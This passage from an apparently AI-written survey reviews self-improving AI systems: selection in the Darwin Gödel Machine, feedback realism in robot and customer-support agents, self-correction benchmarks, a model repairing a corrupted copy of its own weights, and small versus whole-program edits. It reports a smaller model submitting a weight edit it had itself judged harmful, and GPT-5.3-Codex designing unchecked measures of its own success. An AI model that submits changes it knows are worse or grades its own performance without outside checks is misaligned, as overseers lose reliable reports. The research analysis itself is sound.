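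He simulated each run 2,000 times. The simulated edits had an average effect of zero, with a spread estimated from the real run, and produced a working agent as often as the real edits did. Each test score included some random error. The simulation followed the DGM's rules for choosing parents and admitting agents to the archive.

| SWE-bench run | Best real score | Median best score in simulation | Range of the middle 90% |
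|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Starting agent makes all edits | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No selection by score | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

So selection among edits that are no better than neutral on average is enough to reproduce all three results, but it may not be what happened. He took the spread, the error and the share of working agents from the same runs that the simulation was meant to reproduce, and the ranges are wide enough to fit other explanations. The simulated curve for the run without selection is flat because the simulation assumes that the edits had no real effect and that all the variation was noise.

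The true average gain per edit may also have been slightly positive. The measured average in the full DGM run was 1.1 points over 39 edits, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the true average could be zero or 2. The run without selection narrows this range a little, because by He's calculation it would very probably have climbed above 23% if unselected edits had gained more than about half a point each on average.

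Edits can average zero without being random. Random changes to a program almost always break it, and few would raise a benchmark score by 6 points. The language model had to write some edits that were real improvements, because performance feedback could only select from the edits it wrote.

Selection also needs enough working agents to choose from, and self-editing seems to have helped produce them. By He's count, 49% of attempts in the full DGM run on SWE-bench produced a working agent, close to Zhang and colleagues' figure. When the starting agent made all the edits, the share was 33%, and it fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second. On Polyglot, the shares were 75% and 23%. The starting agent apparently was less successful at editing its descendants as they became less like it.

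This analysis explains the gap between 50% and 39% differently from Zhang and colleagues, who argue that better coding agents are also better at improving themselves, so that gains build on each other. The analysis found no sign that edits by better agents raised the score more, and its figures suggest instead that self-editing provided more candidates to select from. That advantage is limited, because a system in which 43% of attempts already work, as in the first half of the DGM run, can increase its supply of working agents by a factor of 2.3 at most.

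A system doesn't have to reject every change that lowers its score. Two ancestors of the DGM's best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both. The DGM kept them in its archive, and later edits on the same branch more than made up for the loss.

Performance feedback also covers only what the score measures. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a digital avatar agent for TaoLive whose harness an AI system edits with a developer's approval. The first round of edits raised accuracy from 82.40 to 92.13 but lowered a separate measure of effectiveness to 84.16. The second round reached 92.55 for accuracy and 92.75 for effectiveness. Judged by accuracy alone, the second round would have seemed to add little. Further rules for rare cases made one or both measures worse, so the developers kept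 the second version.

### Environmental feedback

A practice score is useful only if the practice tasks cause the same failures as real use. *WiSI* (Liu and Du, 2026) shows how much can go wrong when they do not. In its simulations, robots move through houses and answer questions about what is there, such as how many objects of a certain kind are in several rooms. A robot can use its own weak vision model or send a picture over a wireless network to a stronger one. On a congested network, uploads of large pictures take too long and fail.

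A Python program controls the robot, and a language model edits this program after reading records of its runs. In each of four rounds, the model proposed two new versions. The system tested both versions and their parent on the same 40 tasks and kept the best of the three. Liu and Du repeated the process eight times for each of several network conditions, then tested the final programs on 400 other tasks.

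| Network during self-modification | Success on a perfect network | Success under heavy congestion |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 82.2% | 40.0% |
| Light load | 84.0% | 75.1% |
| Moderate load | 83.6% | 75.2% |
| Heavy congestion | 79.0% | 77.2% |
| Half perfect, half congested | 83.0% | 77.5% |

Programs developed on a perfect network worked well there but failed more than half of the tasks under congestion. In one example, such a program tried to upload whole pictures 17 times, and every upload timed out. A program developed under congestion sent smaller or cropped pictures, needed five uploads and got every answer right. The practice network did not have to match the real one exactly, since programs developed under a light load also worked well under heavy congestion, presumably because the light load caused enough failed uploads for the editor to detect them.

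The experiment also separates the effect of realistic failure records from that of realistic scores. Liu and Du ran a version in which the editor read records from a perfect network while the system chose among programs by their scores under congestion. Replacing those records with records from the congested network raised final success by 23.1 points (95% interval 16.8 to 28.7). When the editor had seen congestion, all 12 of the initial first-round responses that contained code used smaller or cropped pictures, compared with 3 of 13 when it had not. Error feedback clearly steered the edits in this experiment. The failed uploads had a common cause that the editor could see and change, unlike most failures in the DGM's logs.

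A simple formula shows why realistic scores could not make up for unrealistic records. If a failure occurs in a share π of tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent tasks is

1 − (1 − π)ᴺ

On a perfect network, π is zero for failed uploads, so no number of tasks will reveal them. Longer testing did not help with selection either. Liu and Du ran each of 16 hand-written programs 64 times and chose the one that did best in those runs. When the runs used a perfect network, the chosen program did 29.0 points worse under congestion than the best of the 16. The gap was 3.8 points when the runs used the congested network.

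Realistic practice still had an advantage of 40.9 points in 20 houses that were new to the system, and of 24.4 points when Liu and Du replayed recorded mobile network speeds. But they have not yet tried the method on physical robots, and the houses and most of the vision results were also simulated. The simulation reported every failed upload immediately and graded every answer accurately, which rarely happens in real use.

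#### Delay and noise

Feedback from real users is slower and less certain. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers customers' questions using prompts that evolve automatically. The system combines and varies the best existing prompts, scores the new ones on a set of test cases and keeps the top scorers. It discards prompts that violate fixed business rules. It typically runs this cycle once a week, and each cycle takes hours to days.

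Products, help articles and the underlying language models change over time. If more customers get wrong answers the week after a prompt change, the cause may be the new prompt or an outdated help article. The system therefore keeps the language model and the help content fixed during each round of prompt editing.

It also has no answer key for most conversations, so rule-based checks and language models grade the answers. On a sample of 100 support chats, this grading agreed with human judgement 87% of the time. Agreement fell to 67% when the graders gave one overall score instead of separate marks for qualities such as whether the help articles supported the answer. An edit may therefore raise the grade without improving the answers.

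To find out whether customers benefited, Wang and colleagues at LinkedIn randomly assigned users to the old or the new system for two weeks. The share of questions that customers resolved without human help rose by 9.0 percentage points, and the share of cancellations by 4.8 points. The share of requests that the agent sent to the right place rose by 30.6 points. Both groups used the service at the same time, so outside changes affected them equally. This is good evidence that the new system was better, but it does not show that the self-edits caused the improvement. The new system also let the agent decide when to search the help articles, while the old one had a hand-written prompt and a fixed search procedure. Wang and colleagues did not test the evolved prompts separately on live users.

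The delay is longer for rare failures. Suppose that one in 500 tasks for the invented file-search tool involves a file of more than a megabyte. By the formula above, 50 practice tasks have about a 10% chance of including one. The chance rises to 86% after 1,000 tasks in real use, but an agent that handles 100 tasks a day takes ten days to complete that many, and it may have edited itself several more times by then. A single complaint might also be a misunderstanding. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about sports data that combines related failures from different days and proposes an edit only when there is enough evidence. This keeps the system from reacting to accidents, but it also means that users face real faults for longer.

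Physical robots are harder still. *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) notes that trials are expensive, the scene has to be reset after each attempt, and a robot often gets little indication of whether it is succeeding. Designers therefore tend to confine learning to a practice period. In *EmbodiedEvo*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent practise each robot task in a single scene and save reusable code and notes on what went wrong. New agents then use this material, without updating it, in scenes they have not seen. This worked about as well as giving the new agents the full record of the practice runs, and cost 53% less to run.

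The system in *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) does all its self-improvement in simulation and stays fixed once it controls a physical robot, so a bad reaction to an unusual real-world event cannot permanently change the system. But if the simulation omits a problem that the robot meets in practice, just as a test on a perfect network omits failed uploads, the system cannot learn to handle it until someone adds it to the simulation.

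## How does a self-debugging system find and repair its own faults?

A failed upload or a customer's complaint is a symptom of a fault. To repair the fault, a system has to find the cause, change it and check that the change worked. Some systems can only have the model review its own work, while others can run experiments on themselves.

### Rereading without outside evidence

Two methods from 2023 made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, criticises it and then revises it. In Self-Debug, by Chen and colleagues, a model corrects its own programs after either running them or explaining them in words, depending on the version.

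Running a program produces new evidence that rereading it does not. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that gains made with outside feedback do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. A stricter test is *intrinsic self-correction*, in which the model has only the question and its own first answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to reasoning problems and found that models struggled to correct their answers and sometimes performed worse after trying.

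One might have expected better, since it is often easier to check a solution than to find one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this difference into a measurable quantity, the *generation-verification gap*. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it through a choice among several answers. Let G be the share of a model's single answers that are correct. Let V(n) be the share of questions answered correctly when the model writes n answers to each and a verifier picks one of them. The gap is positive when

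V(n) > G

If a model is right 40% of the time on a single attempt and 55% of the time when it can pick from eight attempts, the gap is 15 points. Song and colleagues found that a variant of this gap grows steadily with the computation used in a model's initial training. Larger models should therefore gain more from filtering their own output and learning from what passes.

But a model can have a positive gap without being able to spot its own errors, because the verifier can be a majority vote, which picks the most common answer without judging any of them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, voting alone produced a positive gap on three test sets. Voting fails when most attempts share the same mistake, and a model that rereads a single answer can't use voting because it has no other attempts to compare.

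### Newer tests of self-correction

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models miss their own errors because they cannot recognise them or because they do not look for them. Tsui planted the same error in two places. In one condition, the user's message claims that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replies. In the other, the model's own answer already contains the claim, and the model continues from there. The *self-correction blind spot* is

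1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after making the same error itself, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The 14 open models in the test averaged 64.5%. None of them was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers.

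Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could have corrected the error in most of these cases. Tsui traces the problem to training data. A typical example in the ordinary training conversations Tsui examined contains no words like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

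These errors were planted, though, and natural ones seem harder to catch. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and not corrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case a reminder to look again would not help.

The blind spot is also only partial. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even non-reasoning models can recover from errors planted in their own chain of reasoning. This is compatible with Tsui's result, because a model with a blind spot of 64.5% still corrects its own errors about a third as often as it corrects a user's.

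Reasoning models often reread their work without being asked, but they rarely change their answers. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that over 90% of their reflections confirmed the answer they had already reached. Many of those answers were correct and needed no change. More worryingly, the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where there is more to correct. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, including reasoning models, although hard questions could cause both.

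*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) is more favourable. It reports significant gains from self-correction, especially on tasks with several steps. Models improved with and without external sources, but the results were steadier when they could consult them.

Much of this disagreement may come down to how many answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked 29 open models, some of them reasoning models, as they revised answers to yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics and questions about cause and effect. If a is the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then

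change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Four of Zhang's cases show how the terms combine:

| Model and task | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | −1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school mathematics | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | +6.5 points |
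| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, cause and effect | 213 of 805 (26.5%) | 49 of 1,441 (3.4%) | +7.3 points |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points while the larger one lost accuracy, because 89% of the larger model's first answers were already right. Part of the smaller model's gain probably comes from its poor first attempt, which scored 17.4%, well below what the model scores on such problems when it can write out its reasoning first.

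Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Reading was the worst task, with losses in 20 of 28 cases. Zhang also tried five wordings of the request to revise on 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, and the more forceful ones spoiled more additional answers than they corrected. It sometimes helped to have a small classifier decide, from the first answer, whether to revise. On the reading questions, the classifier raised Qwen2.5-7B from 80.8% to 86.0%, whereas revising every answer had lowered the score to 72.3%. But on cause and effect, it kept Qwen3-Coder-30B at its original 56.1%, when revising every answer would have raised the score to 83.7%. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that every test was independent of the data used to tune the classifier.

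Huang and colleagues' finding is therefore too broad. Some models, including reasoning models, now correct their reasoning without outside evidence, but not reliably, and a model that is usually right has little to gain from reviewing its answers. The newer tests do not show whether the same is true of the strongest models of late 2026, because Zhang tested only open models and the closed models that Tsui names, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, are older.

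### From symptom to cause

A system that can run itself and measure the result gets better evidence of its faults than it would from a second reading. Fan and colleagues recorded in detail how their 27-billion-parameter model used such evidence to repair a damaged copy of itself.

The model has 64 layers. For every piece of text, each layer reads a list of numbers called the *hidden state* and adds its results to it through large grids of weights called *output matrices*. In a copy of the model, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one output matrix in layer 30 with random values about 200 times as large as the normal weights, and the copy then solved nothing. They had first tried noise 20 and 60 times as large as the normal weights, which left accuracy nearly unchanged.

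When researchers deliberately damage a model's weights, they know a repair exists. If the model fails to fix a weakness in its ordinary weights, they can't tell whether it edited badly or whether no small edit could have worked.

The model was told only that some values in a copy of itself were corrupted. It could read and change the copy's weights in Python but could not train them. It could also run the copy up to 20 times, to read its hidden states or to compare versions with and without an edit in a paired test. The undamaged model did the reasoning, so the fault could not affect its judgement.

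The session took 45 turns. The model started from the copy's answers to 64 practice problems. All the answers were wrong. About 30% repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and the rest were broken text, mostly short.

Next, the model read the copy's hidden states. Their values grew from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last, and some were not valid numbers. The model wrongly guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers. It tried clipping the weights (reducing every weight above a limit to that limit). In the paired test, the share of answers that ran out of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) rose from 31.2% to 68.8%, so the model dropped the edit. It also dropped a second edit that did not help.

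It then measured the weights directly, dividing the largest weight in each output matrix it examined by the median. The ratio was 1,397 in one matrix of layer 30, the one Fan and colleagues had damaged, and at most 162.3 in all the others.

The first edit after this discovery also failed. The model clipped the matrix at five times its median and did the same in layer 0, and 81.2% of the answers ran out of tokens, compared with 37.5% without the edit. The limit was probably too low, since every matrix has some large weights. The model dropped this third edit but kept the diagnosis, and raised the limit to 15 times the median m:

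new weight = old weight if its size is at most 15m, otherwise 15m with the same sign

The model had concluded that the damage was widespread, so it applied the rule to the matrix in layer 30 and to 19 output matrices in layers 0 to 10. The copy then solved 25% of the problems in a short test. Resetting some other settings as well made the result worse, so the model removed that change. In a longer test, the edit corrected 16 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, and the model submitted the edit.

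On 200 held-out problems, the repaired copy solved 33.0%, compared with 0.0% before the repair and 58.5% for the undamaged model. Fan and colleagues then tested parts of the edit separately. Clipping only the matrix in layer 30 restored accuracy to 55.0%. When they clipped only the other 19 matrices, the model solved one of the 200 problems.

The diagnosis was thus nearly enough for a full repair, but the unnecessary changes lowered the score by 22 points. The paired tests did not reveal this loss because they compared the edit with a copy that solved nothing, so even a partial repair looked like a clear success. The model would have had to test the layer-30 clip without the other changes to detect the loss.

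The repair removed a general fault, not just a difficulty with mathematics. On 600 problems from six image benchmarks not used in the session, the repaired copy scored 70.2%, compared with 7.3% for the damaged copy and 84.3% for the undamaged model. None of the 139,264 weights in the damaged rows returned to its original value, but the noise was now too small to overwhelm the rest of the network.

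This fault was in some ways easy to find, because damage strong enough to stop the copy from working also stood out in a simple statistic. A fault from ordinary training or an earlier self-edit might leave no such outlier. The smaller models in the experiment still missed it. The 9-billion-weight model's code printed the spread of every matrix of this type in its own damaged copy, and the damaged matrix's value was about eight times that of any other. The model did not comment on the difference and submitted an edit to other weights, after which its copy still solved nothing.

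### Editing undamaged weights

With its weights undamaged, the 27-billion-weight model had no known fault, but many of its answers ran out of tokens. Nearly all the answers it finished were correct. In some unfinished answers, the model had already reached the solution and then kept repeating that it was about to write it down.

At first, Fan and colleagues left the decision about an edit entirely to the model. In its first session, the model weakened a pattern in its hidden states that seemed to accompany the repetition. This helped on ten problems it had picked because its answers to them were repetitive, but made almost no difference on a broader set of thirty, so the model withdrew the edit.

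For the second session, Fan and colleagues lowered the limit from 16,384 to 4,096 tokens per answer, which made tests faster. The model compared its hidden states in finished and unfinished answers and edited the late layers, where they differed most. Most of its tests showed that this made things worse. It then moved to layer 8, computed the average hidden state of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones, and took the direction u from the first average to the second. It weakened what the layer writes along that direction by 5%, changing each of two output matrices W to

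W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

The model submitted this edit after all three tests of it were favourable. Accuracy on the 39 practice problems in those tests rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 held-out problems, it rose only 1.1 points, from 57.2% to 58.3%. The practice problems had also guided the search for the edit, which tends to inflate a score. The held-out test allowed four times as many tokens, so fewer answers were left unfinished for the edit to fix.

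#### One added check

In later sessions, Fan and colleagues added a check on 256 practice problems that the model could not see or use. After learning the result, the model chose whether to submit its edit. Of the first eight sessions, three ended without an edit because the model's own tests had rejected everything it tried. The other five reached the check:

| Session | Edit | Change in the check | Decision | Change on held-out problems |
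|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised a timing setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5 |
| 2 | Changed one direction in the last layer | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 5 | Raised a decay setting in one layer | +0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 6 | Lowered the decay setting in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 8 | Raised the timing setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |

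The check gave the model a reason to withdraw two edits that had little measurable effect, but it could not reliably rank the others. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 each gained 2.5 points in the check, with a standard error of 1.2. On the held-out problems, one gained 6.6 points and the other may have gained nothing.

It is also unclear how much the check contributed to the better results, because in these sessions the model could compare up to four edits at once, had half an hour more, and followed an instruction to test the parts of an edit separately. There were also eight attempts, and most did not produce an improvement.

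Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But every session restarted from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains did not build on each other. The order of the results depended on luck, since three edits of different quality have a one in six chance of arriving from worst to best. In the opposite order, accuracy would have dropped from 63.8% to 57.8%.

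The gains are also closely tied to answers that ran out of tokens. The original model left 33.6% of its answers to the held-out problems unfinished. The edit from session 8 reduced this share by 7.5 points, to 26.1%, and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. The edit from session 2 reduced it by 4.8 points and raised accuracy by 4.0. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers had become stuck in a loop, so a higher token limit might have let the model finish some of the others without any edit, although with more computation per answer. The results give little reason to think that the model learned any new mathematics.

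#### Weaker editors and open questions

The 9-billion-weight model's edit of its undamaged weights reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to 0.0%, and every answer became garbled text that continued to the length limit. Before submitting the edit, the model had concluded that its changes "made things worse or had no effect". The 4-billion-weight model solved nothing in any test of its edits, but kept adding more until it had changed 240 parts of itself, then withdrew them all at the end. The 2-billion-weight model made no edits and described itself as a text model without actual weights. Each of the smaller models had only one complete session on its own undamaged weights, so another attempt might have gone differently.

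All the models in the preprint come from one family, Qwen3.5. The edits to undamaged weights improved scores on mathematics problems, but Fan and colleagues did not report how these edits affected other abilities. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the outlet's automated newsroom, found no independent replication by 26 November 2026.

The experiment also did not test whether a model has any special insight into its own weights. The 27-billion-weight model found its edits through measurements that a different model could have made with the same tools. Fan and colleagues cite a November 2026 blog post by Takehi and colleagues, in which a much stronger model repaired a small reasoning model that kept repeating itself. Having a different model of the same size repair the same damaged copy would show whether it matters that the model is editing a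 copy of itself.

### Debugging a model in development

Companies also use models to find faults in the development of those same models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (5 February 2026) called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. They monitored the training run with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which also looked for patterns during training and proposed fixes. Engineers used Codex to adapt the harness and to trace errors in how the harness presented context to the model.

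This is evidence that such models were useful for debugging in a real development project, where faults are messier than a block of noise inserted on purpose. People still ran the project, and OpenAI describes staff using Codex as a tool rather than a model changing its own weights and deciding whether to keep the result. Early versions helped train and deploy later ones, and some of the faults OpenAI mentions were in the software around the model.

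OpenAI wrote that the work went much faster, but the announcement, which also promoted a new product, gives no figures for the time saved, the faults found or the proposed fixes that were wrong. One researcher wanted to know how much more work the model did per turn. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote simple text-matching rules to count signs of progress and user satisfaction in the session logs, ran them and reported that users were happier and the agent made more progress. The model therefore helped design the measure of its own performance, and OpenAI does not mention an independent check of those rules.

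## Do many small corrections beat one large change?

A system that has found a fault has to decide how much to change at once. It can make one correction, test it and keep it if it helps, or it can rewrite the whole prompt or program. The argument for small steps predates language models and depends on conditions that self-editing systems only partly meet.

### Keeping what already works

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made the basic argument in *Design for a Brain*. In "Adaptation in Iterated and Serial Systems", a chapter of the 1960 edition, he asked how a complex organism can adapt to a complex environment without taking "almost infinite time".

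Suppose a machine has 20 parts, and each try has a one-half chance of setting a part correctly. If the machine starts from scratch after every failure, all 20 parts have to come out right in the same try. The chance of that is (1/2)²⁰, so it takes about a million tries on average. If the machine instead works on one part at a time and keeps each part once it is right, each part takes two tries on average and the whole job takes 40.

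The machine can do even better by retrying all the wrong parts together and leaving the right ones alone, which takes about six rounds. So the saving comes from keeping partial successes, and small steps are only one way to do that. A large change works even faster if the machine can check each part separately.

That condition is hard to meet. If the only feedback is whether the whole thing works, the machine can't identify which parts to leave alone, and it again needs a million tries. A self-editing agent is usually somewhere in between. A score over 50 tasks gives it more information than a single pass or fail, but doesn't identify which part to change.

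The shortcut from a million tries to 40 also requires that the parts interact weakly, if at all. If repairing one part breaks an earlier one six times out of seven, the machine still succeeds, but it takes about seven times as long. The DGM's SWE-bench run was close to this, since a typical edit broke nearly as many tasks as it fixed. *Adaptation in the multistable system*, the next chapter of Ashby's book, distinguishes environments whose parts affect one another strongly, which he calls richly joined, from those whose parts are only weakly connected.

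### Random changes and reasoned ones

Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, gave a different argument for small steps in 1930. He pictured an organism as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait, and the best possible organism as another point at distance d. A mutation moves the organism by a distance r in a random direction. If θ is the angle between this move and the direction of the optimum, the square of the new distance is

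d² + r² − 2dr cos θ

The mutation helps only if this is less than d², which means that cos θ must be greater than r/2d. When there are many dimensions, most random directions are nearly at right angles to the right one, and cos θ roughly follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. Therefore

chance that the change helps ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With 100 dimensions and a distance of 1, a change of size 0.05 helps about 40% of the time. A change of size 0.5 helps less than 1% of the time.

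The geneticist Motoo Kimura later objected that a helpful mutation also has to survive. A mutation that gives its carrier a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population, because it starts in a single individual that may leave no descendants. Mutations with larger benefits are more likely to survive. If the chance of survival is proportional to the size of the change, medium-sized changes are the most likely to both help and survive. In the example with 100 dimensions, the best size is about 0.15, and 23% of changes of that size help.

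In a self-modifying system, small gains get lost because they are hard to measure. By a standard formula, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain g if the number of tasks is about

7.85 × v / g²

where v is the variance of the difference between child and parent on a single task. If each version tries each task once, v is close to the share of tasks whose result changes. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, that share was about 22% for a typical edit. At that rate, a gain of 10 points takes about 170 tasks to detect, and a gain of 1 point takes more than 17,000. A small edit may change fewer results, but even if it changes only 3% of them, a gain of 1 point takes about 2,300 tasks. Testing ten such edits one by one would take 23,000. Testing all ten together would take about 230, provided that their gains add up.

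Fisher's model also assumes that changes are random, whereas an editor has some idea of what is wrong, and a better diagnosis allows a larger edit. Let d be the distance to the optimum and c the cosine of the angle between an edit and the direction of the optimum. Any edit shorter than 2dc helps, and the best length is dc. In 100 dimensions, a random edit typically has a c of about 0.1 in size, and c is negative half the time. If a diagnosis raises c to 0.5, the best length is 0.5d, a size at which random edits almost never help.

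An edit's length is also a poor predictor of the size of its effect. In He's first controlled study, losing or rewording one line about answer length and format coincided with a much larger drop in the score. A hundred lines of new code, on the other hand, have no effect if the agent never runs them.

### Finding the change that did harm

Small edits also make it easier to identify which change caused harm, whereas in a bundle a good change can hide a bad one. If one part of a bundle raises the score by 6 points and another lowers it by 4, the bundle gains 2 points and passes the test despite the harmful part. Something similar happened when Fan and colleagues' model repaired its damaged copy, since it made the right correction along with unnecessary ones that lowered the score by 22 points.

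A system can sometimes find a harmful change after making several at once. Suppose exactly one change in a bundle of 16 lowered the score. The system undoes eight of them and tests again. If the score recovers, the harmful change is among the eight it undid; otherwise it is among the other eight. Halving the remaining group each time, the system can find the change in four tests.

But this works only if every test gives a clear answer and the changes do not interact. If two changes cause a loss only in combination, undoing half the bundle can remove the loss without showing which change to fix. The 16 changes have 65,536 possible combinations, too many to test. Testing each edit alone also misses interactions. Lin and colleagues found that the gains from separate harness edits do not always add up. Ren and colleagues' system takes a middle course by writing its edits separately, so that it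 can compare them, and then combining several in one child.

### Rewriting a file of lessons

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides strong evidence for small additions. This Zhang and Hu are not the pair who presented the DGM. One case study in the paper uses AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps such as email. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, an existing method in which a model keeps a file of useful lessons and rewrites the whole file at every step.

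After 60 steps, the file was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no file. The researchers call this *context collapse*.

The ACE method stores lessons as a list of short entries. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful. After a task, the model draws lessons from what happened and writes them as a few new or corrected entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so the model never rewrites the whole list. A further step removes near-duplicates.

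Qizheng Zhang and colleagues also ran ACE without the small additions. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, and an agent completes a scenario only by succeeding at every task in it.

| Version | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No file of lessons | 63.7% | 42.9% |
| ACE without small additions | 67.3% | 46.4% |
| ACE with small additions | 76.2% | 64.3% |

Small additions account for 8.9 of the 12.5 points that ACE gained on individual tasks. Rewriting the file instead still gave better results than having no file, but it lost much of what the agent could have learned.

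The collapse is partly a reason to check rewrites. A rule that rejects any new file less than half as long as the old one would have stopped the 122-token version without running any tasks, and a system that kept the previous file could have gone back to it. The case study shows the danger of rewriting without such safeguards, and a rewrite that had them might do better.

Small additions can limit the damage from a bad lesson. On FiNER, a benchmark for labelling items in financial documents, the researchers made the model write deliberately harmful lessons at regular intervals. With a harmful lesson at every fifth step, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% without harmful lessons and 70.7% with no file of lessons. The agent did worse than with no file only when every step produced a harmful lesson, which reduced accuracy to 66.7%. The researchers did not run this test with whole rewrites,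 which might have limited the damage just as well.

Small additions also don't prevent mistakes from piling up. When ACE updated its file during the FiNER test without access to correct answers, it kept wrong lessons as reliably as right ones, and accuracy was 67.3%, 3.4 points below the model without a file.

Qizheng Zhang and colleagues note that some tasks benefit more from short, general instructions than from a growing file. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later method whose files range from about 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The paper reports that this method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer practice runs, though training accuracy is weak evidence of performance on new tasks.

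### Editing one part or the whole

ACE protects old lessons by preventing the model from changing them. In the second study, He tested whether an agent gets the same protection when its editor may change only one part of it. The editable instructions had seven modules, one general and one for each category of question. The editor either rewrote all seven or changed only one, which He chose to match the category of the failure.

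The shop-database agent had a library of helper functions as well as its instructions. For this agent, He used knowledge of the right code to choose which function to fix, or chose the instructions if no function was to blame. In the results below, the editor saw the failure it was meant to repair. Half of the parents had planted faults.

| Agent | What the editor could change | Correct held-out answers broken | Change in held-out accuracy |
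|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Everything | 6.4% | +1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | One module | 5.9% | +1.8 points |
| Phi-4-mini | Everything | 12.8% | +2.1 points |
| Phi-4-mini | One module | 16.7% | −0.4 points |
| Shop-database agent | Everything | 0.3% | +4.4 points |
| Shop-database agent | One module | 4.7% | +11.2 points |

One-module edits were not generally safer. They broke slightly fewer correct answers with Qwen3-4B, but the difference was no larger than the effect of changing only the spaces and line breaks in the prompt. With Phi-4-mini and the shop-database agent, they broke more.

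In the shop-database agent, a wide scope often did not lead to a large edit. Of 357 whole rewrites that produced a working agent, 186 left the agent exactly as it was, so they neither broke nor repaired anything. One-module edits changed more and gained more, but part of their advantage came from He's choice of module, whereas a real editor would have to find the fault itself.

Limiting edits to the right module can matter more than showing the editor a relevant failure. In one comparison, Qwen3-4B had a planted rounding rule, but the editor was shown a failure from an unrelated category. When the editor could change only the arithmetic module, its edits corrected 65% of the held-out answers that the rule had made wrong, compared with 8% when it could change everything.

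#### Screening and repeated edits

He then let the editor choose the module, with or without *regression screening*. With screening, the editor had up to three attempts, and the system kept the first child that scored no lower than its parent on 180 separate questions. The table shows the change in accuracy on held-out questions.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rewrite | +1.2 points | +2.4 points |
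| Whole rewrite with screening | +1.9 points | +3.7 points |
| One module, chosen by the editor | +3.7 points | +0.5 points |
| One module, chosen by the editor, with screening | +3.7 points | +3.2 points |

For Qwen3-4B, choosing one module to edit improved accuracy, and screening added no further gain. The improvement came entirely from parents with the planted rule, because every method slightly lowered the accuracy of parents without it. For Phi-4-mini, the planned comparisons showed no clear difference in accuracy between methods. But screening reduced the share of correct answers that one-module edits made wrong, from 15.0% to 7.9%. It did this by discarding bad children, without improving the edits themselves.

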